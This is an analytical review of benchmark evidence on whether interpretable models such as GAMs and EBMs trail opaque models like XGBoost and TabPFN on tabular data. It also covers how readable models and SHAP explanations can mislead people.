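Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. They compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common models on twenty datasets, half with yes/no outcomes and half with amounts. They tuned the models in 68,500 training runs, about 245 for each model on each dataset. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) lists the common models as linear or logistic regression, a single decision tree, random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost (another library for boosted trees) and two neural networks.

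Because of the word "strict", that conclusion means only that an interpretable model need not always be less accurate. A few datasets where a GAM is more accurate are enough to support it, even if XGBoost is slightly ahead on most of the others.

Five of the six researchers had published a smaller comparison with detailed results for each model. In *GAM(E) CHANGER OR NOT?*, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) tested seven interpretable and four opaque models on twelve datasets, mostly with default settings. They measured classification by F1 (higher is better) and regression by RMSE (lower is better). F1 combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. The table shows results for seven of the datasets.

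| Dataset | Rows | Measure | Linear or logistic regression | Single tree | EBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 7,043 | F1 | 0.799 | 0.747 | 0.797 | 0.782 |
| FICO credit | 10,459 | F1 | 0.718 | 0.667 | 0.725 | 0.710 |
| Adult income | 32,561 | F1 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.866 | 0.868 |
| Airline satisfaction | 103,904 | F1 | 0.875 | 0.950 | 0.945 | 0.963 |
| Violent crimes | 1,994 | RMSE | 0.312 | 0.620 | 0.311 | 0.343 |
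| Bike rental | 17,379 | RMSE | 0.499 | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| California housing | 20,640 | RMSE | 0.352 | 0.261 | 0.181 | 0.163 |

Single trees did worst, losing to XGBoost on all twelve datasets, though the tree was slightly better than the explainable boosting machine (EBM) on airline satisfaction. Linear and logistic regression beat XGBoost on five datasets, all with 10,459 rows or fewer, but did far worse on bike rentals and house prices.

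Zschech and colleagues describe the difference between the best interpretable and the best opaque model on each dataset as marginal. The largest differences were 0.012 in F1 and 0.019 in RMSE. But the RMSE difference comes from the bike rental data, where the EBM's RMSE of 0.060 is 46% higher than XGBoost's 0.041, and its mean squared error is more than twice as large. The comparison also picks the best of seven interpretable models and the best of four opaque ones after seeing the test results, which gives the interpretable models more chances to score well by luck. One of the seven, a neural network called ExNN, has the best interpretable score on airline satisfaction, but it first mixes all the features together, and Zschech and colleagues call its output hardly interpretable when there are many features.

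The default settings make the opaque models look weaker too. The single tree beat the random forest on six of the twelve datasets. Random forests usually beat single trees, so this suggests that the forest's settings reduced its accuracy.

Near-identical scores can also mean that a dataset is a poor test. On records of 5,110 patients, about 5% of whom had a stroke, all eleven models had an F1 between 0.917 and 0.930. If F1 is an average over both classes, weighted by their size, then predicting "no stroke" for everyone scores about 0.928, and most of the models did no better than that.

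Dimitriadis and colleagues tested a single additive model, CoGA²M, on many more datasets. It adds up a curve for every feature and a surface for every pair of features. They ran it without tuning on the 300 datasets of TALENT, a public benchmark that includes results for about 30 other models. It ranked 11th on the regression tasks and 7th of 32 on both the two-class and the multi-class tasks, close to the benchmark's leading boosted trees and neural networks. However, it is only loosely interpretable, because a reader has to inspect 435 surfaces for a dataset with 30 features.

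In *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) searched the literature up to November 2024 and collected 143 peer-reviewed papers that tested both a GAM and a neural network on the same real data, covering 430 datasets in total. Neither model type was consistently better by RMSE, AUC or $R^2$ (the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains). Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features, though this advantage narrowed over the years.

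The review covers a wider range of applications than any benchmark, but its opaque models are a weak standard of comparison. Most were ordinary neural networks, and boosted trees usually outperformed these on tabular data at the time. When a paper reported several versions of a model, the reviewers recorded the best-performing one, so a team that tried twenty networks and one GAM would have given the networks an advantage.

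### Which interpretable models do best

Billa and colleagues ranked sixteen interpretable models on 137 regression and 79 classification datasets from the PMLB collection. They tuned each model in up to 50 trials per setting and left out artificial datasets, whose exact formulas might favour some methods. They included no opaque models, so the results do not measure the accuracy gap, but they help show which interpretable model to compare with opaque ones.

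In regression, the EBM had the best average rank. Behind it came a group of three:

- Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula by combining operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms.
- IGANN, a GAM that learns its curves with neural networks.
- Polynomial regression with a penalty that removes unhelpful terms.

Single trees, nearest-neighbour prediction and plain linear models ranked lowest. A study that uses linear regression or a small tree as its interpretable model will therefore usually find a larger gap than one that uses an EBM.

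The EBM had a significantly better average rank than symbolic regression, but the gap was not significant in a test that also accounted for the size of each difference in $R^2$. The EBM evidently did better more often, but not by large or consistent margins. This is a good result for symbolic regression, since its output is a single short equation.

Symbolic regression did especially well on small samples, but did worse relative to other models as the number of rows grew. Billa and colleagues checked whether it had run out of time, but longer searches did not help. The formulas stayed short even when there was enough data to support longer ones, which suggests that the rule for choosing among them penalised length too heavily. A fixed limit on formula size reduces accuracy more when there is more data.

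There was no such ranking in classification. The EBM had a small lead and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, did badly, but the other methods overlapped too much for Billa and colleagues to rank them. They also trained a model to predict which of two methods would do better on a new dataset, based on properties such as its size, number of features and class balance. The model worked for most pairs of methods in regression but hardly at all in classification. The ranking was still unclear when they scored predicted probabilities instead of yes/no decisions, so the coarseness of yes/no scoring is not the only cause.

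The closest evidence for the missing comparison with opaque models comes from Jia and colleagues, whose EBM ranked higher than XGBoost but not TabPFN on small regression datasets from the same collection.

### TabArena and the meaning of Elo

The most closely watched comparison is TabArena, a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) manually examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They removed duplicates, tables derived from images or text, artificial data and tasks nobody would want to solve in practice. The first version included sixteen models, among them the EBM and linear or logistic regression, but no standalone decision tree.

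By default, TabArena trains each model eight times on different parts of the training data and averages the predictions, so the EBM on its leaderboard is not exactly the single model a reader would inspect. Its strongest entries also average models with different settings, selected from up to 201. When the target is an amount, an average of EBMs is still a sum of curves and pairwise terms, although the EBMs may use different pairs and the sum can be long. When the outcome is yes or no and the probabilities are averaged, the resulting model is no longer exactly additive on the log-odds scale.

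TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. If models A and B have ratings $E_A$ and $E_B$, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_A - E_B)/400}}$$

An Elo lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss, a win rate of about 91%. A default random forest has a rating of 1,000. A win counts the same whether the model's error is 30% or 0.1% lower, so Elo measures how often one model beats another, not by how much.

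Prior Labs published TabArena results for TabPFN-3.5 and its main competitors in September 2026. TabPFN-3.5 had a rating of 1,866, and a slower version that does extra computation for each table had 1,910. The best boosted trees, tuned and averaged, were LightGBM at 1,404, CatBoost at 1,394 and XGBoost at 1,352. These results leave out the EBM and the linear models, so they don't show how far interpretable models trail TabPFN-3.5.

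The same tables also report "improvability", the average reduction in error from switching to the best model on each dataset. It was 7.0% for TabPFN-3.5 and 16.1% for CatBoost. If both figures came from one dataset, the best model's error would be 93.0% of TabPFN-3.5's and 83.9% of CatBoost's, so TabPFN-3.5's error would be about 10% lower than CatBoost's. The last column below gives the same rough calculation for smaller and larger datasets.

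| Datasets | CatBoost Elo | TabPFN-3.5 Elo | Expected wins for TabPFN-3.5 | Its error compared with CatBoost's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 | 1,394 | 1,866 | 94% | 10% lower |
| 36 with up to 10,000 training rows | 1,349 | 1,796 | 93% | 10% lower |
| 15 with 10,000 to 100,000 | 1,600 | 2,293 | 98% | 9% lower |

For AUC, the error is the distance from 1. Reducing that error by 10% raises an AUC of 0.900 to 0.910, so a model that scores higher 94% of the time may still offer an improvement that many users would not notice.

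On the larger tables, TabPFN-3.5's lead in Elo is about 250 points greater, but its lead in error is about the same. With more rows, chance affects each comparison less, so an advantage of the same size wins more often. If the foundation model's lead in error came only from better starting assumptions, it should shrink as tables grow. It shows no sign of shrinking up to 100,000 rows, although the larger tables are different datasets and may differ in other ways.

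Relative error can exaggerate small differences between models that are already nearly perfect. Prior Labs says that two datasets account for most of TabPFN-3.5's deficit in improvability against TabFM+, a version of Google's foundation model. On both datasets, the models already have an AUC above 0.997. Raising AUC from 0.997 to 0.998 removes a third of the error but changes almost nothing in practice.

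Prior Labs was testing its own product, and five of TabArena's seven original authors are listed as contributors to the company's report. But the data and code are public, which makes errors easier to find. A benchmark from the French company Neuralk AI had a similar result. According to *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, the newest foundation models won about 83% of the benchmark's 189 classification tasks, and boosted trees or tuned neural networks won the rest.

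### Grouped, temporal and large tables

TabArena splits each table into training and test rows at random. Prediction is harder when a hospital buys a model trained elsewhere, or when a lender uses last year's records to judge this year's applicants. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark from several of the same researchers, includes such cases, and some of its tables have a million rows. In its grouped tasks, the test rows come from a group absent from the training data, such as another hospital or country. In its temporal tasks, the test rows come from a later period than the training rows.

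TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on BeyondArena, but tuned and averaged neural networks did better on the grouped, temporal and large tables. Many of the temporal tables are also large, which makes it hard to separate the effects of time and size. Among tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best competitors on both grouped and temporal tasks. Prior Labs had added grouped data to the artificial tables it uses to train the model, so part of the improvement comes from preparing for this kind of test. The published comparison includes no interpretable model.

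Dimitriadis and colleagues tested the additive model CoGA²M under changed conditions. In each dataset, they used an evolutionary search to find a connected region that a model trained on the remaining rows would predict badly, and held that region out as the test set. They then measured how much $R^2$ fell compared with an ordinary random split. It fell less for CoGA²M than for LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets. One plausible reason is that a tree gives every case in the missing region the value of a neighbouring leaf, while a smooth curve continues across the gap.

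The average advantage was 0.247 in $R^2$ and the median was about 0.12, but two datasets, on laptop prices and treasury rates, account for more than 60% of the total. A model whose accuracy falls less doesn't necessarily predict more accurately. The researchers also constructed these regions to be difficult rather than observing a real change. The result still weakens the assumption that the model with the lowest error on a random split will have the lowest error in use.

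Billa and colleagues created a different kind of shift by testing each regression model on a quarter of the outcome range that it had not seen in training, such as the most expensive houses. The EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest. Single trees fell in rank, as expected of models that can only predict averages of outcomes in their training data.

### Medicine and credit

In *FlagGAM*, Zhao and Welsch (2026) compared interpretable and opaque models on small public datasets from medicine and lending. They split each dataset at random 1,000 times, each time training on 80% of the rows and testing on the rest. Their EBM had no pairwise terms, so it could correct a wrong assumption of linearity but not missing interactions. The table gives the average AUC.

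| Dataset | Logistic regression | EBM without pairs | XGBoost | Share of the gap closed by the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.836 | 0.855 | 0.866 | 63% |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 86% |
| Heart disease | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.908 | 70% |
| German credit | 0.758 | 0.792 | 0.815 | 60% |

Replacing straight lines with curves closed most of the gap on all four datasets. The remaining gap was between 0.001 and 0.023. On the credit data, a gap of 0.023 means that out of 1,000 random pairs of one good and one bad borrower, XGBoost ranks 23 more correctly than the EBM. Using many random splits reduces the effect of any one lucky split, but the splits reuse the same few hundred patients or borrowers, so they cannot show how well the results carry over to other people.

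Zhao and Welsch's own model, FlagGAM, is more restricted than an EBM. It describes each numerical feature with at most two thresholds, such as "albumin is 2.97 or lower", which a doctor or loan officer can state in a sentence. On German credit it had an AUC of 0.775, about halfway between logistic regression and the EBM. In tests that deleted values or added noise to them, it lost less accuracy on average than the other models.

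On the larger FICO credit-scoring dataset, however, Zschech and colleagues found no gap. The EBM had an F1 of 0.725, logistic regression had 0.718, and the best of the four opaque models had 0.722. These differences are smaller than the variation between test runs. The single tree scored clearly lower, at 0.667, but Vidal and colleagues matched a small random forest on FICO data with a tree of about 16 leaves, so a better-built tree might have done well here too.

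### Why the estimates differ

The accuracy gap ranges from zero on FICO to a doubled squared error on bike rentals. This variation comes from several of the researchers' choices as well as real differences between the datasets.

One difference between the studies is how they selected datasets. Grinsztajn and colleagues removed datasets on which a linear model did nearly as well as the complex ones, which left only cases with a gap. Zschech and colleagues looked for medium-sized tasks of social or commercial importance, where human behaviour makes many outcomes noisy. For TabArena, Erickson and colleagues accepted only 39 of 300 datasets from the collection behind TALENT, the benchmark on which CoGA²M did well. A model's rank on TALENT is therefore weak evidence of its rank on TabArena.

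Tuning can change accuracy about as much as some of the differences under study. On TabArena, tuning and averaging raised LightGBM from 1,178 to 1,404 Elo. By the same rough calculation as before, this reduced its error by about 5%, half the gap between CatBoost and TabPFN-3.5.

In the mostly untuned comparison by Zschech and colleagues, a neural GAM called NAM had an RMSE above 1.1 on all five regression datasets, while the EBM's was never above 0.73. They attribute NAM's poor results to its default settings. Averaging over all GAMs would have made additive models look very inaccurate, but reporting only the best one leaves those poor results out.

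The size of the gap also depends on which models count as interpretable. On German credit, XGBoost leads logistic regression by 0.057, a model built from simple thresholds by 0.040 and a model that may use any curve by 0.023. All three alternatives are interpretable in the decomposable sense. Requiring that a person be able to work through the model by hand would exclude most EBMs and leave short formulas, small trees and compact lists of thresholds.

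The same scores can make the accuracy gap look large or small, depending on how it is measured. On all four medical and credit datasets, XGBoost ranks above logistic regression. Its error, measured as the distance of its AUC from 1, is between 18% and 47% lower. But under a version of Hand's measure that counts improvement over guessing (an AUC of 0.5), logistic regression achieves between 82% and 99% of XGBoost's improvement. A lender who knows what a wrongly ranked borrower costs can choose between these measures, but a benchmark that covers dozens of unrelated tasks has no such cost on which to base the choice.

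### How the results bear on the three explanations

On many datasets, corrected simple models recover most of the lost accuracy, as the compensation view predicts. In Zhao and Welsch's medical and credit data, curves alone closed 60% to 86% of the gap. In Zschech and colleagues' comparison on California housing, an EBM with ten pairwise terms closed about 94% of the gap in mean squared error between linear regression and XGBoost. In those cases, much of the opaque model's advantage came from the linear model's wrong assumptions.

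These benchmark results support only part of Panton and colleagues' argument. The best-documented mistake is assuming straight-line effects, which trees of depth one can already correct. Their argument is about the extra depth that wrong link functions, composite responses and mixed populations seem to require. None of the benchmarks includes results for a changed link function or a sum of several formulas. Where pairwise terms helped, the cause may have been a real interaction or one of these three problems.

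If Rudin is right, accuracy gaps should be small on noisy data. The overlapping classification results of Billa and colleagues fit that prediction, as does the FICO dataset, where even logistic regression did about as well as the opaque models. In Zhao and Welsch's results, the fit depends on how the gap is measured. Breast cancer is the easiest of their four prediction tasks and German credit the hardest, so the credit data probably contain more noise. Logistic regression trails XGBoost in AUC by 0.007 on breast cancer and 0.057 on credit, the opposite of the predicted pattern, but every model is close to perfect on breast cancer, which leaves little room for a difference in AUC. As a share of logistic regression's error, the gap is 47% on breast cancer and 24% on credit, which fits the prediction.

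If opaque models capture structure that simple ones miss, their advantage should grow with the amount of data. Doohan and colleagues found this pattern for neural networks and GAMs. Zschech and colleagues' results also show it: the EBM beat XGBoost on five of the seven datasets with fewer than 11,000 rows, and XGBoost beat the EBM on all five larger ones, which had between 17,379 and 103,904 rows. Default settings may exaggerate the contrast, because an untuned XGBoost model overfits most easily on small samples. The large datasets also cover different subjects from the small ones and may contain more joint effects. Researchers could isolate the effect of size by training both models on increasingly large samples from the same large dataset and retuning them each time.

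## Whether the corrected model can still be understood

A corrected model that matches XGBoost has little advantage if people find it just as hard to follow. Some corrections add much more for a person to read than others.

### What each correction adds

Changing the link function adds no weights. With a log link, the reader only has to think of effects as percentages instead of dollars. Logistic regression is harder to read because it works with odds. A feature that doubles the odds raises a risk of 1% to about 2%, but a risk of 50% to 67%, so the same weight changes the risk by different amounts for different people.

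A GAM replaces each weight with a graph. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) reports that in practice the curve for a numerical feature is usually a series of steps, and describes how to convert such a model into a tree. If the model has 20 features with ten steps each, the tree could need up to $10^{20}$ leaves, while the GAM fits on 20 small graphs. Each pairwise term adds a surface, which software usually draws as a heatmap.

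Multiresp sums $S$ log-linked formulas, so it has $S$ times as many weights as a single formula. The table shows how much a person would have to read for a dataset with 20 numerical features.

| Model | Whole model | One feature's effect | One prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 21 numbers | 1 number | 20 products, added up |
| GAM | 20 graphs | 1 graph | 20 look-ups, added up |
| GAM with ten pairwise terms | 20 graphs, 10 surfaces | 1 graph and, on average, 1 surface | 30 look-ups, added up |
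| Multiresp with three components | 63 numbers | 3 numbers and the size of each component | 60 products, in three sums |
| Tree of depth six | Up to 63 questions and 64 leaves | Every question about that feature | Up to 6 questions |

The tree is the quickest to use for a single case, but it is a poor guide to what a feature does, because the same feature can appear in many branches with different thresholds. Hara and Hayashi (2016), in *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable*, suggested calling a tree model interpretable if it divides the cases into fewer than about ten regions. A tree of depth three meets that standard and a full tree of depth six does not, although Billa and colleagues count both as simulatable. Letting each question apply a curve to its feature instead of a single threshold can shrink a tree. *Literati* (2026) argues that this compresses repeated splits, and that a smaller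 tree gives people a better chance of tracing its predictions by hand.

Multiresp is harder to read than its 63 numbers suggest. Panton and colleagues write that a reader can still see each feature's effect on the prediction at a glance. That is true of each component but not of the total. If $\lambda_s$ is the size of component $s$ and $\lambda$ the total, a small change in feature $j$ changes the total by a proportion of

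$$\frac{\partial \log \lambda}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda}\,\beta_{js}$$

The feature's effect is an average of its weights, with larger components counting for more. The sizes of the components depend on all the other features, so the effect does too.

In the artificial lion data, turning the second coin from tails to heads multiplies component A by four and divides B and C by four. If all three components start at 4, they become 16, 1 and 1, and the total rises from 12 to 18. If they start at 1, 16 and 1, they become 4, 4 and 0.25, and the total falls from 18 to 8.25. A reader who knows the coin's three weights therefore still has to calculate the size of each component to tell whether heads means more injuries. The components also have no names, so someone has to guess which one represents bites.

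Panton and colleagues doubt that anyone would want more than three components. With ten, a reader would face ten graphs per feature, which they consider only slightly better than looking through hundreds of trees. They add that data from ten distinct groups may have no interpretable model. Even three components may be too many for datasets with hundreds of columns, which they say are typical in industry. With 300 features and curved effects, a three-component model would have 900 graphs.

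### The break between depth one and depth two

Correcting a wrong assumption often reduces the tree depth that boosted trees need, but Panton and colleagues warn that a lower depth may not make the model much easier to understand. The important difference is between depth one and depth two. A sum of depth-one trees, or stumps, is a generalized additive model (GAM) with step functions, so 20 graphs, one per feature, completely describe a model of a thousand stumps on 20 features.

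With boosted trees of depth two, one graph per feature is no longer enough to describe the model. Suppose the trees have learned that blue adds 100 dollars to the price of a small gemstone and 300 to the price of a large one. The partial dependence graph for colour shows that blue adds 200 dollars, which is wrong for every stone.

A depth-two model can still be described completely, but this may take a surface for each of the 190 pairs of features. At depth three, there are 1,140 possible groups of three features, and no flat picture can fully show the joint effect of three numerical features. A correction that reduces the required depth from six to three may therefore show that the data are simpler than they seemed, but the model is still too complicated to inspect.

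Even a few pairwise terms make a model harder to understand. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* points out that a prediction no longer splits into one contribution per feature, because each pairwise term belongs to two features. No single plot shows a feature's whole effect. In a GAM with pairwise terms for the bicycle rental data, the effect of the hour is spread over one curve and seven surfaces.

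CALM uses only two curves for the hour, one for working days and one for days off. With at most one such condition per feature, it closed 83% of the gap in RMSE between the plain GAM and the GAM with pairwise terms. CALM models typically have only about eight more curves than a GAM. But the hour's own curves don't always show its full effect. CALM has different temperature curves for day and night, so the prediction can jump at the hour when the model switches between them. The designers mark this jump with a dotted line and an arrow.

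### Two ways a readable model can mislead

A person can read every number in a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, because different numbers can give the same predictions.

This happens when features are correlated. Suppose that every car in a dataset has been driven exactly 10,000 miles a year. The formula can then describe the loss in value in any of these ways:

- 450 dollars less per year of age
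- 45 dollars less per thousand miles
- 225 dollars less per year and 22.50 less per thousand miles
- 450 dollars more per year and 90 less per thousand miles

For each car in the data, all four versions predict the same price, although the last one seems to show that cars gain value as they age. Their predictions differ only for cars that break the pattern, such as an old car that has hardly been driven.

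Real features are rarely correlated this perfectly, but a strong correlation still makes the weights uncertain. In a linear regression with two features whose correlation is $r$, each weight's standard error is $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times as large as it would be without the correlation. At $r = 0.95$, that factor is 3.2. The curves of a GAM become uncertain in the same way. A tree may use age alone, which could lead a reader to conclude that mileage doesn't matter. Panton and colleagues advise recording extra features, even ones that correlate strongly with existing columns. Following this advice can therefore make a formula simpler but its weights harder to interpret.

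The second problem arises in models with pairwise terms, because part of a feature's own effect can move into a joint term. The table shows three ways to write the gemstone prices, each of which reproduces the list exactly.

| Version | Constant | Blue adds | Large adds | Joint term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from a small red stone | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 for large blue stones, otherwise 0 |
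| Start from the average price | 300 | 200, from −100 to +100 | 300, from −150 to +150 | +50 for small red and large blue stones, −50 for the others |
| Put everything in the joint term | 0 | 0 | 0 | All four prices |

Someone who looks only at the graph for colour could conclude that blue is worth 100 dollars, 200 dollars or nothing.

Software can avoid this ambiguity with a fixed rule, such as requiring the joint term to average zero for each colour and each size, as in the second version. The result then depends on which stones are in the data. If 90% of the stones of each colour were large, the average effect of blue would be 280 dollars instead of 200, even though no price had changed. When features are correlated, it is even harder to separate their individual effects from their joint effects.

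When several models are equally accurate, analysts can also choose which one to show. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) treats this choice as an opportunity, because GAMs with similar accuracy can have visibly different graphs, and some may suit a particular user better. But a graph that is easier to read is not necessarily closer to the true effect.

### What people understand in experiments

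In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested whether people understand interpretable models better than opaque ones. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education group saw models that predict which students will fail, and the real estate group saw models that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000.

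Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a linear regression or a decision tree, and one opaque model, a random forest. Some of the forests came with explanations from SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features. For each model, participants predicted its output for one case and named the feature that most affected its predictions overall.

Participants did no better with the interpretable models, which they rated as more confusing. The differences in performance were not statistically significant for either task in either group (p-values ranged from 0.09 to 0.30). Participants had particular trouble with the tree diagram. In the housing study, 71 of the 84 people who saw the linear regression chose the house's grade as the most important feature, but only 20 of the 76 who saw the tree did. Bell and colleagues found that people often chose the feature in the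 tree's first question or in one of its last. The feature in the first question isn't always the most important, because one that appears in several later questions can matter more overall.

These results do not show that people understood the forest. All participants had seen how important each feature was to the model overall, so those with the forest could answer the second question by repeating that information. Nobody had to find a mistake in a model, which is what engineers used readable models to do in Rudin's manhole project. The forest was also not the most accurate opaque model. Among the quarter of houses that each model scored highest, 85% were expensive for XGBoost, compared with 78% for both the tree and the forest that participants saw.

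In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) studied whether people recognise what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. About half saw a logistic regression that predicted the risk of disease from seven health measurements, and the others saw a decision tree that used three.

Each participant saw the model itself and three other kinds of explanation. For each, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to determine whether one statement was true, but not the other. The table shows how often participants were right when the explanation gave enough information.

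| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Map of how two features change the prediction | 85% |
| Chart ranking the features by importance | 68% |
| Smallest change that would reverse the prediction | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so seeing the complete model helped surprisingly little. Participants did even worse on the statements that an explanation left open. The best result was 39%, for the explanations that described the smallest change. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight questions, although it was correct for four. With the model itself and the importance chart, participants who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that they could not.

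People who saw the tree were worse at recognising these limits than people who saw the logistic regression. Xuan and colleagues also found that participants tended to take the first question in the tree for the most important feature, as in the study by Bell and colleagues. Evidently, people can read too much into a model that looks simple.

Both experiments gave people only a few minutes with each model, so a trained analyst might do much better. But most of the corrected models are more complicated than a tree with three features. In a newer and much smaller experiment by CALM's developers, 25 people answered questions more accurately from CALM's curves than from the heatmaps of a GAM with pairwise terms. This supports the view that surfaces are harder to read, but the evidence is limited because the sample was small and the developers were testing their own method.

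### Keeping the opaque model and explaining it

If people struggle even with small readable models, an organisation might prefer to keep its most accurate model and explain the predictions afterwards. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, defend this option against Rudin, who objects that such explanations can misrepresent the model. They argue that explanation methods designed for a particular kind of model can reflect it faithfully, and that researchers can test which ones do. They also argue that incomplete explanations can be useful, because a complete one can overwhelm people and hide a fault in the detail, while a partial one may still reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant. However, most of their examples are methods for image recognition, not for data in tables.

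SHAP and LIME are two of the most common methods for explaining opaque models that use tabular data. LIME fits a simple model around each case. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) reports the objection that both methods only approximate the opaque model for a specific input and do not fully capture how it works.

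Selbæk and Hammer (2026, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*) measured how much information about the opaque model such explanations lose. They turned each explanation into one curve per feature, then added up the curves' values for each new case. If the curves describe the model well, the sums should be close to its predictions. They tested SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE), which builds a curve from small changes in a feature.

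The AUCs in the table are averages over real classification datasets. The last column also covers regression datasets and shows the share of the variation in the opaque models' predictions that the curves reproduced.

| Model or explanation | AUC | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models (average of four kinds) | 0.917 | – |
| GAM with smooth curves | 0.900 | – |
| SHAP curves | 0.895 | 80% |
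| Partial dependence curves | 0.890 | 70% |
| Linear model | 0.883 | – |
| ALE curves | 0.870 | 71% |
| LIME curves | 0.845 | 54% |

The GAM closed half of the gap between the linear model and the opaque models, which still scored 0.017 higher in AUC on average. But the SHAP curves, read on their own, predict slightly worse than the GAM and miss a fifth of the variation in the opaque model's predictions. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the GAM's remaining gap to interactions, but they did not test a GAM with pairwise terms, which might have closed some of it.

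They also prove that when the features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible summary with one curve per feature. For the gemstones, with equal numbers of each type, this summary reproduces 93% of the variation in price but is wrong by 50 dollars for every stone. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation is right about any particular case.

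Correlated features are a problem here as well, because partial dependence curves are computed partly from the model's predictions for combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a new car with 150,000 miles on it. In artificial data where every pair of features had a correlation of 0.85, the curves reproduced about 90% of the variation for two tree ensembles but only 54% for a neural network. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the tree ensembles did better because their predictions for unusual combinations stay within the range of values they learned from the data.

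The objection that explanations are only approximate doesn't fully apply to SHAP, because its contributions for a single case add up exactly to the prediction. But people can still misread them. Suppose an opaque model has learned the gemstone list perfectly. A large blue stone costs 600 dollars, which is 300 more than the average stone, and SHAP attributes 125 of the difference to colour and 175 to size. A customer might conclude that a large red stone would cost 125 dollars less, when it would actually cost 300 less. With the log-link formula, the customer could see that blue doubles the price and work out that the red stone would cost 300 dollars.
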